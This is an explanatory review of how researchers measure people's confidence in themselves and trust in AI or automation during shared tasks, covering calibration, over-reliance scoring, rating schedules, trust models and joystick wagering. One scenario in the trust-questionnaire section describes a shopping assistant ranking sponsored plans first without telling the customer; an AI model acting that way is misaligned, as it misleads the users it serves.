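# Measuring people's confidence in themselves and in an AI while they work together

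## What confidence, reliance and calibration mean in a shared task

People who work with an AI continually estimate how likely they are to be right and how likely the AI is to be right. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction try to record these estimates because they seem to affect whether people take the AI's answer, ignore it or hand over the whole job. The estimates also change as people work. Someone who has just caught the AI in a mistake probably has less confidence in it than a minute earlier, but nobody can tell how much less, or for how long, without a record made at the time.

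Much of the vocabulary predates today's AI and comes from research on automation, meaning machines such as autopilots and plant controllers that take over work people used to do. That research was motivated by cases where people relied on automation too much or too little. *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Experiments in which an AI advises and a person decides became common only around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Findings about a robot arm or a self-driving car may not hold for a chatbot, so it matters what kind of partner each study used.

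### One decision and the terms for it

In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes with the help of an AI. In a simple version of such a task, a participant answers whether a stranger earns more than a given sum, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. Researchers took this arrangement, the "judge-advisor" framework, from studies of how people use advice from other people. It is now the usual one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them followed this sequence.

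Suppose the participant, on answering yes, puts the chance of being right at 70%. That is *self-confidence*, a person's belief that a particular answer of theirs is right or, more loosely, that they can do the task. Suppose also that before the AI's answer appears, the participant gives it a 75% chance of getting this question right. That is *confidence in the AI*. Subtract self-confidence from confidence in the AI, on the same scale, and the result is the *confidence gap*, here +5 points. (Older studies of automation do the same subtraction with a trust rating.)

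Many AI systems attach a confidence level to each answer, say 80%, as the system in Li and colleagues' experiment did. This number is an output of the model, and it is easy to confuse with the participant's confidence in the AI. The participant may believe it, discount it or not notice it, so only the participant's own belief counts as confidence in the AI.

*Reliance* is the act of following the AI's advice or handing it the task. If the participant changes yes to no and the stranger does earn more than the sum, the participant has *over-relied* on the AI by following wrong advice. If the participant keeps the yes and the AI was right, the participant has *under-relied* on it by rejecting correct advice in favour of a wrong answer. Reliance can also be partial. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people shift their estimate towards the advice, and when it is a piece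 of writing, they can measure how much of the AI's text appears in the final version.

Relying on AI too much or too little matters for training AI as well as using it, because developers train models partly on human judgements of their output. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists as an open question whether human raters ignore an AI assistant's help or follow it too readily, given how accurate the assistant is.

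### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is therefore broader than confidence in the AI. The most widely used trust questionnaire, the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, asks people to rate whether a system is deceptive, whether it has integrity, and whether they are confident in it. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the scale with written scenarios in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In one scenario, a shopping assistant puts sponsored phone plans at the top of its list without telling the customer, so a reader could think the assistant competent and still not trust it.

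In many experiments, however, only whether the AI is right or wrong is at stake, and the researcher asks a single question such as "how much do you trust it?" The answers are reported as trust but are close to confidence in the AI, and readers have to check the wording of the question to tell.

The distinction between trust and reliance is firmer. In Lee and See's words, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior", and the attitude guides the behaviour but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because they have no time to engage it, because engaging it takes more effort than it saves, or because they trust themselves more. People also sometimes have to use a system they don't trust. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) make the same point about drivers in *Trust in automated vehicles*, and recommend measuring trust, the intention to rely and reliance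 itself separately. A rise in trust ratings after an interface change is therefore weak evidence that people now follow the AI more, and no evidence that they follow it when they should.

### Calibration, with a worked example

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A person can be well or badly calibrated about their own accuracy and about the AI's.

To compute calibration, a researcher needs to know which answers were right and needs confidence ratings that can be compared with the percentage of right answers. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events such as a dinner party with optional advice from ChatGPT, and measured confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. A 5 on that scale corresponds to no particular accuracy, and a dinner party has no single right plan.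 To get something they could score, the researchers deleted one key step from each piece of AI advice so they could check whether people noticed. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further and argue that calibration presupposes someone who can judge whether the AI's output is correct, and that for many real decisions no such judge exists. The objection seems right for those decisions, but calibration still makes sense for tasks with a checkable answer, which most of the experiments use.

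Suppose a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI. Their first answers are right 60% of the time, and their self-confidence averages 80. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the participant's confidence in it averages 70. The participant follows 12 of the AI's 20 wrong answers.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, self-confidence | 80 − 60 | +20 points (too high) |
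| Calibration error, confidence in the AI | 70 − 80 | −10 points (too low) |
| Confidence gap | 70 − 80 | −10 points |
| Over-reliance rate | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |

This person goes along with the AI more than half the time when it is wrong, although we would expect from the averages that they would ignore it too often. On average, they overrate themselves, underrate the AI, and think they are better than the AI when they are much worse.

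The two results are consistent because the calibration error covers all 100 questions and the over-reliance rate covers only 20 of them. Suppose the participant gave the AI a 90 on each of the 12 questions where they followed its mistakes, and about 67 on each of the other 88. Their average confidence would still be 70. This person lacks the ability to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which an average cannot show. The corresponding ability for one's own answers is called *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones, whatever its average level. A designer who saw only the calibration error of −10 would try to raise this participant's confidence in the AI, and might well make the over-reliance worse.

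In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people use an AI tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. They counted over-reliance only when a person was right at first and then switched to wrong advice. They left out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or kept their own opinion.

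If the participant's mistakes in this invented example are independent of the AI's, the participant had already made the same mistake on 8 of the AI's 20 wrong answers (40%). If they stuck to those answers, the 8 are among the 12 wrong answers on which they ended up agreeing with the AI. Only the other 4 are real switches, out of the 12 questions on which the participant started out right and the AI was wrong. The narrower definition therefore gives an over-reliance rate of 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, nearly halving the rate for the same behaviour. Because there are several rival scoring rules, a published rate means little unless the reader knows what the researchers divided by.

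Whether the participant and the AI together do better than the AI alone also depends on under-reliance. On the same assumption, there are 32 questions on which the participant is wrong at first and the AI is right. The participant resists 8 of the AI's mistakes, so they can reject at most 7 of its corrections and still finish above the 80 right answers the AI would get alone. They must therefore accept at least 25 of the 32, which is hard for someone who thinks they are right 80% of the time.

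### How often to take a reading

The figures in the example are all totals or averages over the whole session, so they don't show the order of events. If two people finish with their confidence in the AI at 60, one may have fallen from 85 to 40 after a glaring error at question 30 and then recovered to 60, while the other declined gradually. A questionnaire at the end would record 60 for both, without showing when their confidence changed or which event caused it. Showing this requires a *confidence trace*, the record of one person's confidence over the course of the task. Traces differ a great deal in how finely they track changes in confidence.

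Researchers often ask only once, at the end, because long questionnaires interrupt the task. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) note in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that researchers typically give the 12-item scale only after a block of trials or when the task is over. McGrath and colleagues cut the scale to three items so that researchers could repeat it.

With *fixed-point ratings*, the researcher chooses when people rate their confidence, such as after every trial or every tenth trial. Colombatto and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each event plan. Rating after every trial links a change in confidence to a single trial, whereas rating after every tenth trial links it only to a group of ten. If the AI made two mistakes in that group, the researcher can't tell which one lowered confidence. Fixed-point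 ratings also miss any drop that recovers before the next rating.

A *self-timed rating* lets participants choose when to give it. Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, had 65 people direct a simulated robot arm that stowed cargo on a space station. The arm ran on one of two algorithms, one that put every item in the right place and one that misplaced half. Below the video feed was a trust slider that people could move whenever they liked. The researchers argue that periodic surveys cannot pick out the events that coincide with a change in trust, whereas the timing of a voluntary rating gives a clue to its cause. A weakness of the method is that a slider left untouched for three minutes may mean either that trust was steady or that the participant was busy with the robot.

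An untouched slider does not give a truly continuous record, even if a computer logs its position many times a second. For that, people must have a reason to keep the reading current at every instant, as they do when a joystick's position sets the size of a bet.

Titles don't reliably show which of these a study used. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) collected trust ratings 21 times, once after the first ten videos of an automated car and then after each of the remaining twenty. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) examined moment-to-moment interaction with an automated decision aid. It included questionnaires after the experiment, and on one item people judged how predictable the aid had been "from moment to moment". Many studies of "dynamic" or "real-time" trust measure it at fixed points, and Dekarske and colleagues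 observe that most experiments survey trust at regular intervals.

The interval between ratings also limits what a study can find. Lee and See use the term *temporal specificity* for how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what a machine can do. Someone whose trust drops and recovers within three trials has high temporal specificity, but can appear never to have reacted if they rate their trust only every tenth trial.

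### Asking, betting and inferring

Researchers also disagree about how to measure confidence. One view is that confidence is a belief, so researchers should ask people to report it, even though having to report it may change how they think or behave (*reactivity*). Another is that people lose nothing by giving an inaccurate rating, so they should stake part of their reward on their own accuracy and adjust the stake as they go (a *continuous wager*). A third is that asking causes the problem, and that it is better to estimate confidence from behaviour and physiology, such as how often people check the machine, where they look, and how their heart rate and skin respond. Asking is still clearly the most common method. Of the thirty or so measures of trust in automation that Kohn and colleagues catalogued, sixteen were self-reports, and the most frequently used was a scale that researchers had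 made up for their own study, often with a single question.

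## Rating confidence during the task, at set points or at any moment

The obvious way to find out how confident people are in an AI is to ask them, and convenience isn't the only reason to do it. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that self-report gives the most direct measure of trust in a machine, because trust is an attitude. Behaviour is less direct because it has other causes. Their review describes a mock fire evacuation in which a robot had earlier led people to a waiting room by a roundabout route. Some participants rated it a poor guide and still followed it when the alarm came. A sceptic could reply that what they did is better evidence of what they believed. But someone who doesn't know the way out of a building may well follow a guide they think little of, and without the rating nobody would know that they thought little of it. (In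 a computer simulation of a similar evacuation, ratings and behaviour did agree.)

In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) kept behaviour out of their measure of trust because of these other causes, and used people's own ratings as the "ground truth" for testing a model of trust. Anyone who estimates trust without asking people also needs something to check the estimates against, usually a rating.

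Researchers who collect ratings during the task disagree about whether they or the participants should choose when to rate. When everyone rates at the same set points, the series has no gaps and can be compared across people. Letting participants choose the moment loses these advantages, but it may let researchers link a change in trust to its cause.

### What a rating at the end misses

A series of experiments with a mobile robot shows why researchers collect ratings during a task. Lewis and colleagues describe how the robot drove through a course of boxes whose labels gave directions such as "turn right". The operator could read the labels through the robot's camera, while the robot appeared to read a code printed beside them. When it took a wrong turn, it seemed to have misread the code. The operator could let the robot navigate or take over the steering.

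Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, made the robot unreliable at different stages of a run. The drops in reliability changed people's trust, as well as how often and when they switched between modes. According to Lewis and colleagues, trust ratings made after the run fell most when the robot was unreliable in the middle or at the end. Early failures may have little effect on trust, or their effect may no longer show by the time people give their ratings.

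In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) had people press a button at regular intervals during the run to report whether their trust had gone up or down. Early failures lowered trust, but the usual rating after the run did not show the loss. Trust was also slow to change. In some runs the robot displayed its own confidence, and this feedback changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, but their trust did not change to match. A researcher who inferred trust from the use of automation would therefore have reported a change in trust that people's own ratings did not show.

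Pressing a button to report that trust has gone "up" or "down" takes very little attention, which matters when someone is steering a robot. But it doesn't record how much trust changed, since a slight doubt and a collapse in trust can both produce one press.

### A rating after every trial

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people used a slider to rate their trust in an automated image-recognition aid after each of 40 trials. They first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which was meant to make the pictures harder to remember. In each trial, they saw two pictures, picked the one they remembered and rated how sure they were. They then saw which picture the aid recommended and made a final choice. After the computer told them whether that choice was right, they rated their trust from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust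 it completely", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how often.

The change in trust from one trial to the next could then be sorted by what had happened in between:

| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
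| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust rose after every kind of correct advice and fell after every kind of wrong advice. In a simple average of the rows, the falls were nearly three times as large as the rises.

The differences within each half of the table show that people's trust depended on more than whether the aid was right. After correct advice, trust rose more when the person had been wrong at first and then took the advice (+1.9) than when they already had the answer (+1.2). After wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person gave up a right answer to follow it, but by only 3.7 if they ignored it. The researchers call this second difference *outcome bias*, since the aid made the same mistake in both cases and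 only the result differed. That may be right, but people chose for themselves whether to follow the bad advice. They probably followed it when their trust was high, which left more room for it to drop.

The aid's reliability had no detectable effect on the size of these steps, but it did affect final trust. After the last trial, trust averaged 57 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. The researchers' explanation is that a less reliable aid makes more mistakes, and the few points of trust lost after each one add up.

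The same people filled in a version of the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale at the end, and their scores differed from their slider ratings. The 80% group scored 54, about 20 points below their last slider rating. The scale covers more than reliability, so the two numbers needn't agree. Slider ratings can be compared with other ratings from the same slider, but a shared maximum of 100 doesn't make them comparable with questionnaire scores.

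The researchers take three regularities in how trust changes from earlier experiments. *Continuity* means that trust at one moment depends on trust the moment before, as in the time-series model that Lee and Moray fitted in 1992 to ratings from a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Negativity bias* means that a failure changes trust more than a success does. *Stabilisation* means that the average person's trust settles as they gain experience with the same machine.

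### A model of how ratings move

A simple piece of arithmetic reproduces all three. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat a person's trust as if it came from two running totals, α for evidence in the machine's favour and β for evidence against it. Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, a spread of probability between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on α and β. Its average, which serves as the predicted trust rating, is

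α / (α + β).

After a success, α goes up by a fixed amount wˢ and β stays the same. After a failure, β goes up by a fixed amount wᶠ and α stays the same. Each person has their own starting values of α and β and their own wˢ and wᶠ.

Suppose someone starts with α = 6 and β = 4, then adds 1 to α for each success and 2 to β for each failure. Their trust begins at 6/10, or 0.60. If the machine fails on its first attempt, β becomes 6 and trust drops to 6/12, or 0.50. The table shows how much less the same failure lowers trust later on.

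| Experience so far | α | β | Trust now | After one more success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 successes | 26 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 100 successes | 106 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Continuity holds because the totals carry over from one trial to the next. Stabilisation holds because each new event is a smaller share of a growing total. The negativity bias arises partly because failures count double in this example, but it also depends on the current level of trust. When trust is above 0.50, a failure would lower it more than a success would raise it even if the two counted equally, because trust has more room to fall than to rise. The bias can also reverse when trust is low. If the same person starts with α = 2 and β = 8, trust starts at 0.20, and a success raises it by 0.07 while a failure lowers it by only 0.03. So ratings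 that fall further than they rise don't necessarily show that the person gives failures more weight.

If the machine's reliability r stays constant, trust in the model eventually settles at

r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ).

For a machine that is right 80% of the time, the person in the example ends up at 0.67. Only someone who counts successes and failures equally would settle at 0.80. If we read the rating as an estimate of the machine's accuracy, which is a stretch for a trust slider, more experience doesn't correct the error. After 40 trials, the person in the example would rate machines with 70%, 80% and 90% reliability at about 55, 66 and 78 out of 100. The participants in the memory experiment finished at 57, 74 and 82. The example's weights are made up, so this doesn't test the model, but both sets of ratings fall below the machines' reliability.

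Guo and Yang tested their trust model on data from an experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automated detector helped with the threats, and people rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. The researchers fitted the model to 38 people and used it to predict the remaining person's ratings, then repeated this for everyone. The model also learned from that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Its typical error was 7.2 points on a 100-point scale, against 10.1 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 13.9 for another published model called OPTIMo. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the other two models because the researchers had limited both to the detector's record of successes and failures, although OPTIMo's designers had built it to use the operator's behaviour as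 well.

Because the model only adds up totals, the order of events makes no difference to the final value. The person in the example ends at 26/32, or 0.81, whether one failure comes before or after 20 successes. The robot experiments seem to contradict this, because people who rated the navigating robot after a run gave it lower ratings when it performed badly late in the run than when it did so early. The model also leaves out the person's own answers, although in the memory experiment those answers affected how much trust changed.

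Guo and Yang acknowledge that they also assume the machine's ability never changes, each result is either a success or a failure, and the person learns the result immediately. These assumptions suit a threat detector in a laboratory, but they fit a chatbot poorly if its developer updates it every few months, or if the user discovers its mistakes a week later or not at all.

### Three types of trajectory

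An average trust curve can look smooth even if hardly anyone's trust changes smoothly. Guo and Yang examined their 39 participants individually and found three types. *Bayesian decision makers* adjust their trust to the machine's performance and then settle, roughly as the model predicts. *Oscillators* swing between higher and lower trust. *Disbelievers* report low trust almost throughout, whatever the machine does. Guo and Yang sorted participants by their average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and by how far their ratings departed from the model's predictions.

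Chung and Yang found the same three types in a larger drone experiment with a less accurate detector. Each of the 130 participants completed 100 ten-second trials, using a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a target while an automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear". They could check the drones' pictures themselves, but only by switching away from the circle and losing points there. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time. After each trial, participants learned whether it had been right and rated their trust in it. The researchers classified 91 people as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators.

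The types differed in their behavior as well as their ratings. Disbelievers followed the detector without checking on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian group, and this lowered their score for holding the circle. They were not detectably better at finding threats. Since the researchers had sorted people by their ratings alone, the difference in behavior is decent evidence that the ratings measured something real.

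The fitted numbers also complicate the idea of a negativity bias. Averaged over all 130 people, a failure counted for more than a success (2.57 against 1.64), but this was largely due to the disbelievers, for whom a failure counted about 15 times as much. In the Bayesian group, which made up 70% of the sample, a success counted for slightly more than a failure (2.21 against 1.88). With that group's average starting totals, about 232 and 128, one failure would still lower trust by 0.33 points out of 100 and one success would raise it by only 0.22, because trust starts above the midpoint. These are group averages that a few extreme people may have skewed, so they don't describe any one participant. Still, they suggest that most people's trust falls more after a failure than it rises after a success because of where it is on the scale.

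"Oscillator" is the least informative of the three labels. Using that group's average values, the model predicts trust that starts at about 0.52 and stays there after 100 trials, so the label mostly means that the model couldn't track these people's trust. Their trust may really have swung, but they may just as well have moved the slider carelessly, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. The number of types is also uncertain. Chung and Yang mention two other research groups that sorted people on different features, including their behavior, and each found two types.

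Chung and Yang also tried to predict each person's type in advance from a personality and attitude survey, and were right 70% of the time. Labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been just as accurate, since 91 of the 130 people were of that type. Their method did identify some disbelievers and oscillators, which using one label for everyone could not do. But a designer who wants to know how a new user's trust will change would probably learn more from a few early ratings than from the survey.

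### Letting people choose the moment

The researcher chose the moments for all those ratings. Dekarske and colleagues wanted to know what people would do if nobody prompted them. Their participants, mostly students working from their own computers, directed the simulated space-station arm through ten trials of four grasps each. In each grasp, the arm picked up a coloured block and put it on a rack. For each trial, the computer chose at random between the error-free algorithm, called Gamma, and the unreliable one, called Echo, and showed its name on the screen. The instructions asked people to adjust the trust slider "throughout the process" but didn't define trust, and nothing happened if they left the slider alone. It stayed where the person had last put it, even when the algorithm changed.

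People moved the slider during 556 of 2,061 grasps, or 27%. When they did, trust fell by an average of 15 points (out of 100) under Echo and rose by an average of 16 under Gamma. These changes are far bigger than those in the memory experiment, but only part of the average change is a reaction to what an algorithm had just done. The rest reflects the difference between the two algorithms. For example, someone who had left the slider at 20 after a trial with Echo had to move it a long way up in the next trial just to make it fit Gamma.

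To analyse the timing of ratings, the researchers used survival analysis, a method that statisticians developed for data such as how long patients live. Here it models the time from when the gripper closes on a block until the person makes their last slider adjustment for that grasp. At every instant, the model estimates how likely someone who hasn't yet made that adjustment is to make it then. It also estimates how much that likelihood depends on whether the arm has put the block down yet, whether the placement is correct, and how much the person trusts the robot.

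Putting the block down mattered by far the most. In the first three grasps of a trial, the rate at which people made their ratings was about seven times as high after the placement as before it, and in the last grasp about ten times. A correct placement raised the rate by roughly 16% in the early grasps, with an uncertainty as large as the effect, and the estimate for trust rounded to zero. People waited to see what the robot did and then rated it, about as promptly whether it had done well or badly. This agrees with what they said afterwards, when 85% of their answers gave accuracy or the placement of the blocks as the reason for changing their trust. (One person had moved the slider to see whether it would affect the robot.)

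The researchers fitted the model only to the 556 grasps that people rated. It therefore estimates when people rate a grasp, if they rate it at all, but can't show why they rated those grasps and not the other 1,505. Knowing why people rate some grasps and not others matters more for reading a confidence trace, because it's hard to tell what an untouched slider means.

In this experiment, the timing of a rating only loosely identified its cause, which weakens the case for self-timed ratings. Most ratings came during the fourth and last grasp of a trial, when people had as long as they liked, whereas earlier they had about ten seconds before the next grasp began. A rating after the fourth grasp could be a response to that grasp or to all four, and its timing is the same either way. If people mostly wait for the outcome, a researcher could ask them right after each one. That would catch nearly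 all the same moments and cover the 73% of grasps that went unrated. However, it would interrupt each person 40 times and lose the few ratings that people made early because they could already see where the arm was heading. For a task that divides into clearly separate attempts with visible results, fixed-point ratings look like the better choice.

### Ratings at the wheel

Driving has no natural breaks for ratings because the car's automation works continuously. Hazards can appear at any moment, and a question on a screen would distract the driver. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019), in *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, therefore had participants rate their trust with buttons on the steering wheel. The 19 participants sat in a moving simulator for 16 drives of three minutes each. The trust rating started at 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. At any time while the car drove itself,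 participants could press the left button to lower the rating by one level or the right button to raise it by one.

Each drive contained four hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. In some drives an alarm sounded for each hazard, in some it never sounded, and the rest also had one false alarm. Average trust was 3.51 when all the alarms worked and 3.18 when none sounded. The researchers also looked for button presses within ten seconds of each event. Trust fell after a missing alarm in 67% of the drives that had missing alarms, but after a false alarm in only 25% of the drives that had one.

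A single missing alarm may have done no more harm to trust than a single false one, although that result makes missing alarms look far more damaging. The comparison is uneven because a drive with missing alarms had four of them, and a drop in trust after any of the four was enough to count, while a drive with a false alarm had only one. If each missing alarm had a 24% chance of lowering trust, independently of the others, about 67% of drives would show at least one drop.

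A press soon after an event doesn't show that the event caused it. Trust also fell within ten seconds of a hazard in 51% of the drives where the alarm had worked properly, presumably because the hazard itself was unnerving. Drivers also reacted at different speeds. The researchers estimated how long four of them took to press the button after a false alarm, and the estimates ranged from 1 to 9.5 seconds, though they were based on very little data. A shorter window would have missed the slower drivers' reactions.

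The buttons did pick up changes in trust while nothing was happening, which a rating after each hazard would have missed. During quiet stretches of 30 seconds, trust rose in 86 drives and fell in 51. However, the system recorded trust as zero whenever the driver took over the steering, and drivers couldn't change that. Those zeros record a behaviour, and a driver may take the wheel for reasons other than distrust. Researchers should remove them before using such a trace to study whether trust leads to reliance.

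In a later experiment, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021, *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*) asked 22 simulator drivers to record their trust periodically with the same kind of buttons, this time on a scale from 1 to 7. Half took a route with an oncoming truck, then an empty road, an obstacle and a pedestrian. On average, their trust rose over the first two stretches and fell over the last two. The other half met the pedestrian first, and their trust dropped sharply. It then climbed slowly for the rest of the route, which included an obstacle and a truck.

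The researchers planned the routes on the assumption that the car could handle all of these incidents safely, and they suggest that trust fell because some incidents were harder and riskier. If so, trust can fall without any failure. Guo and Yang's model doesn't allow this, because it would count every incident the car handled as a success that raises trust. The obstacle is especially hard to explain with the model, because trust fell there on one route and rose there on the other. Perhaps drivers were alarmed by the obstacle when it came after a quiet road but relieved when it came after a pedestrian. Each route had only 11 drivers, so this is weak evidence.

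The same researchers also ran a fixed-point version online. They showed 100 people videos of the three kinds of incident and asked whether they would take over. After each of nine incidents, the participants answered four questions about their trust, and the researchers averaged the answers into one rating. Four questions give a steadier measure than one button, and everyone answered them after every incident. But the participants were in no danger, and a driver could not answer four questions in the middle of a manoeuvre.

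### Asking less often

To interrupt people less, Guo and Yang propose that they rate their trust after every trial only during a short training period, and after that occasionally, when they choose to. The model estimates the ratings in between. On the drone data, with ten training trials, the typical error was 5.9 points out of 100 when people then gave a rating every second trial, 7.2 when they did so every tenth trial and 8.5 every twenty-fifth. Extending the training from 5 trials to 40 lowered the error only from 7.6 points to 6.8.

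On these figures, asking people to rate their trust a fifth as often adds little more than one point of error. That seems acceptable for following someone's general level of trust over an hour's work, but it is too imprecise for studying how they react to a particular mistake. In the memory experiment, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by about four or five points, which is less than the model's typical error even with a rating every second trial. To measure reactions that small, researchers still have to ask for a rating before and after the mistake.

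The test also assumed that ratings come at regular intervals, because its data came from people who had rated every trial. But Guo and Yang's proposal lets people choose when to report, and when people directing the robot arm in the slider experiment could choose, they clustered their ratings after outcomes and near the end of each trial and gave none for most grasps. A model working from such ratings may well have longer gaps to fill, and the gaps may fall where the person was too busy to report.

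## Recording confidence continuously as a bet on one's own accuracy

The people directing the simulated robot arm lost nothing by leaving the trust slider out of date. With a continuous wager, people can lose part of their reward if they leave their bet out of date.

In *Confidence over competence*, Schneider, Calapai and colleagues (2025) built a task around such a bet. Participants played alone, with another person, or with a computer they believed was a person. The study is good evidence on how to measure self-confidence, but only indirect evidence on how people work with machines, because nobody knowingly worked with an AI.

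Schneider and colleagues object that confidence ratings come too late. In most experiments on confidence, people answer first and then say how sure they were, and in between they can notice something they had missed. Someone who realises a second after pressing a button that it was the wrong one will report low confidence in an answer they gave with high confidence. Schneider and colleagues therefore collect the answer and the bet at the same time, which they call "peri-decision wagering". People don't have to stop the task to bet, so in principle the method would suit work such as driving. But the task must have a correct answer at every moment, because the bet can't be scored without one.

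### One joystick for the answer and the stake

The player watches a cloud of white dots on a screen. Some move in the same direction and the rest move at random. The share that move together, the *coherence*, determines how hard the direction is to see. The direction is obvious at 98% coherence and impossible to see at 0%. It jumps by 15 to 135 degrees every 1.25 to 2.5 seconds, and the coherence changes after every ten jumps.

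The player answers by pointing a joystick in the direction the dots seem to be moving, and sets their stake by how far they tilt it. The joystick controls an arc-shaped cursor near the middle of the screen. The arc shrinks from half a circle (180 degrees) with no tilt to 13 degrees at full tilt.

At unpredictable moments, a small disc flashes for a twentieth of a second in the true direction of motion. If the player's arc is in line with it, they score

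accuracy × tilt,

where both numbers run from 0 to 1. Accuracy is 1 for a perfect aim and 0 for pointing the opposite way. If the arc misses the disc, they score nothing. Players earn money according to their score, and they don't know when the next target will come, so a careless stake can cost them at any time. The computer reads the joystick every hundredth of a second.

This example of the bet uses invented numbers, assumes the arc narrows evenly as the tilt increases, and ignores the target's width. If a cautious player tilts the stick to 0.4, their arc reaches about 57 degrees to either side of where they are pointing, while a bold player who tilts it to 0.9 gets an arc that reaches only 15 degrees to either side.

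| Error in the player's aim | Accuracy | Cautious player's score (tilt 0.4) | Bold player's score (tilt 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| 30 degrees | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 (miss) |

If these were the only two possible errors, the bold bet would earn more on average for anyone who made the 10-degree error more than about 41% of the time.

The tilt isn't a percentage, though, so researchers can't work out calibration by subtracting accuracy from it. On the same assumptions, a player with no idea which way the dots were moving would earn most by tilting the stick to about 0.58, because with less tilt they would catch more targets but earn too little from each. A player whose errors were spread evenly up to 10 degrees either way would earn most at about 0.96. A tilt of 0.6 may therefore come from someone who is guessing. Researchers can still check metacognitive sensitivity,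 that is, whether people tilt the stick further when they are more accurate.

### Does the tilt measure confidence?

Schneider and colleagues first had 38 trained participants play alone. Players who were more accurate on average also tilted the stick further on average, with a correlation of 0.62. This correlation compares different people, so it would also appear if good players habitually tilted the stick far and never adjusted the tilt.

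Changes within each person's play are better evidence. People tilted the stick further when the motion was clearer. Within a single level of coherence, they were more accurate in the half of the data with higher tilt. While the dots kept moving in the same direction, both accuracy and tilt rose gradually, except at very low coherence. Changes in tilt also followed changes in accuracy by about 340 milliseconds, a delay too short to detect with ratings after each trial. It was as if people first improved their aim and then noticed that they had.

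A reviewer proposed a simpler explanation in the first round of eLife's published reviews of *Confidence over competence*. Players might point the stick where the dots were going and tilt it according to how strong the motion looked, without judging whether their answer was right. Playing this way would probably still earn them plenty of rewards.

Schneider and colleagues answered this by checking the dots' actual motion. Because most of the noise is random, the true coherence varies slightly around the level they set. If players were following the strength of the motion, it should have been a little stronger when they tilted the stick further. There was no detectable difference at six of the seven levels, and the difference at the seventh was 0.19 percentage points, too small for anyone to see. Moment-to-moment changes in coherence were also unrelated to changes in tilt. The reviewer found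 the new analyses, together with the delay, convincing.

They make it unlikely that players were copying the physical strength of the motion. They are weaker evidence against players copying how strong the motion *looked*, which might build up over a second or two of steady movement, as confidence does. The delay could also be partly mechanical, if players tend to swing the stick round before pushing it outwards.

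In ordinary two-choice tasks, people become more confident in their right answers as the evidence gets clearer, and less confident in their wrong ones. After the reviewer asked about this expected pattern, the revised version of *Confidence over competence* reported that it was absent. Tilt rose with coherence whether the player hit the target or missed it. The paper attributes this to the tilt itself affecting the outcome, since a bold bet is easier to miss with. That is a good reason to distrust the comparison of hits and misses, but the slopes still didn't clearly differ when accurate aim was compared with inaccurate aim. Tilt did show two other signs that earlier studies had linked to confidence. It probably does reflect confidence to a large extent, but the evidence is less clear-cut than for an ordinary rating.

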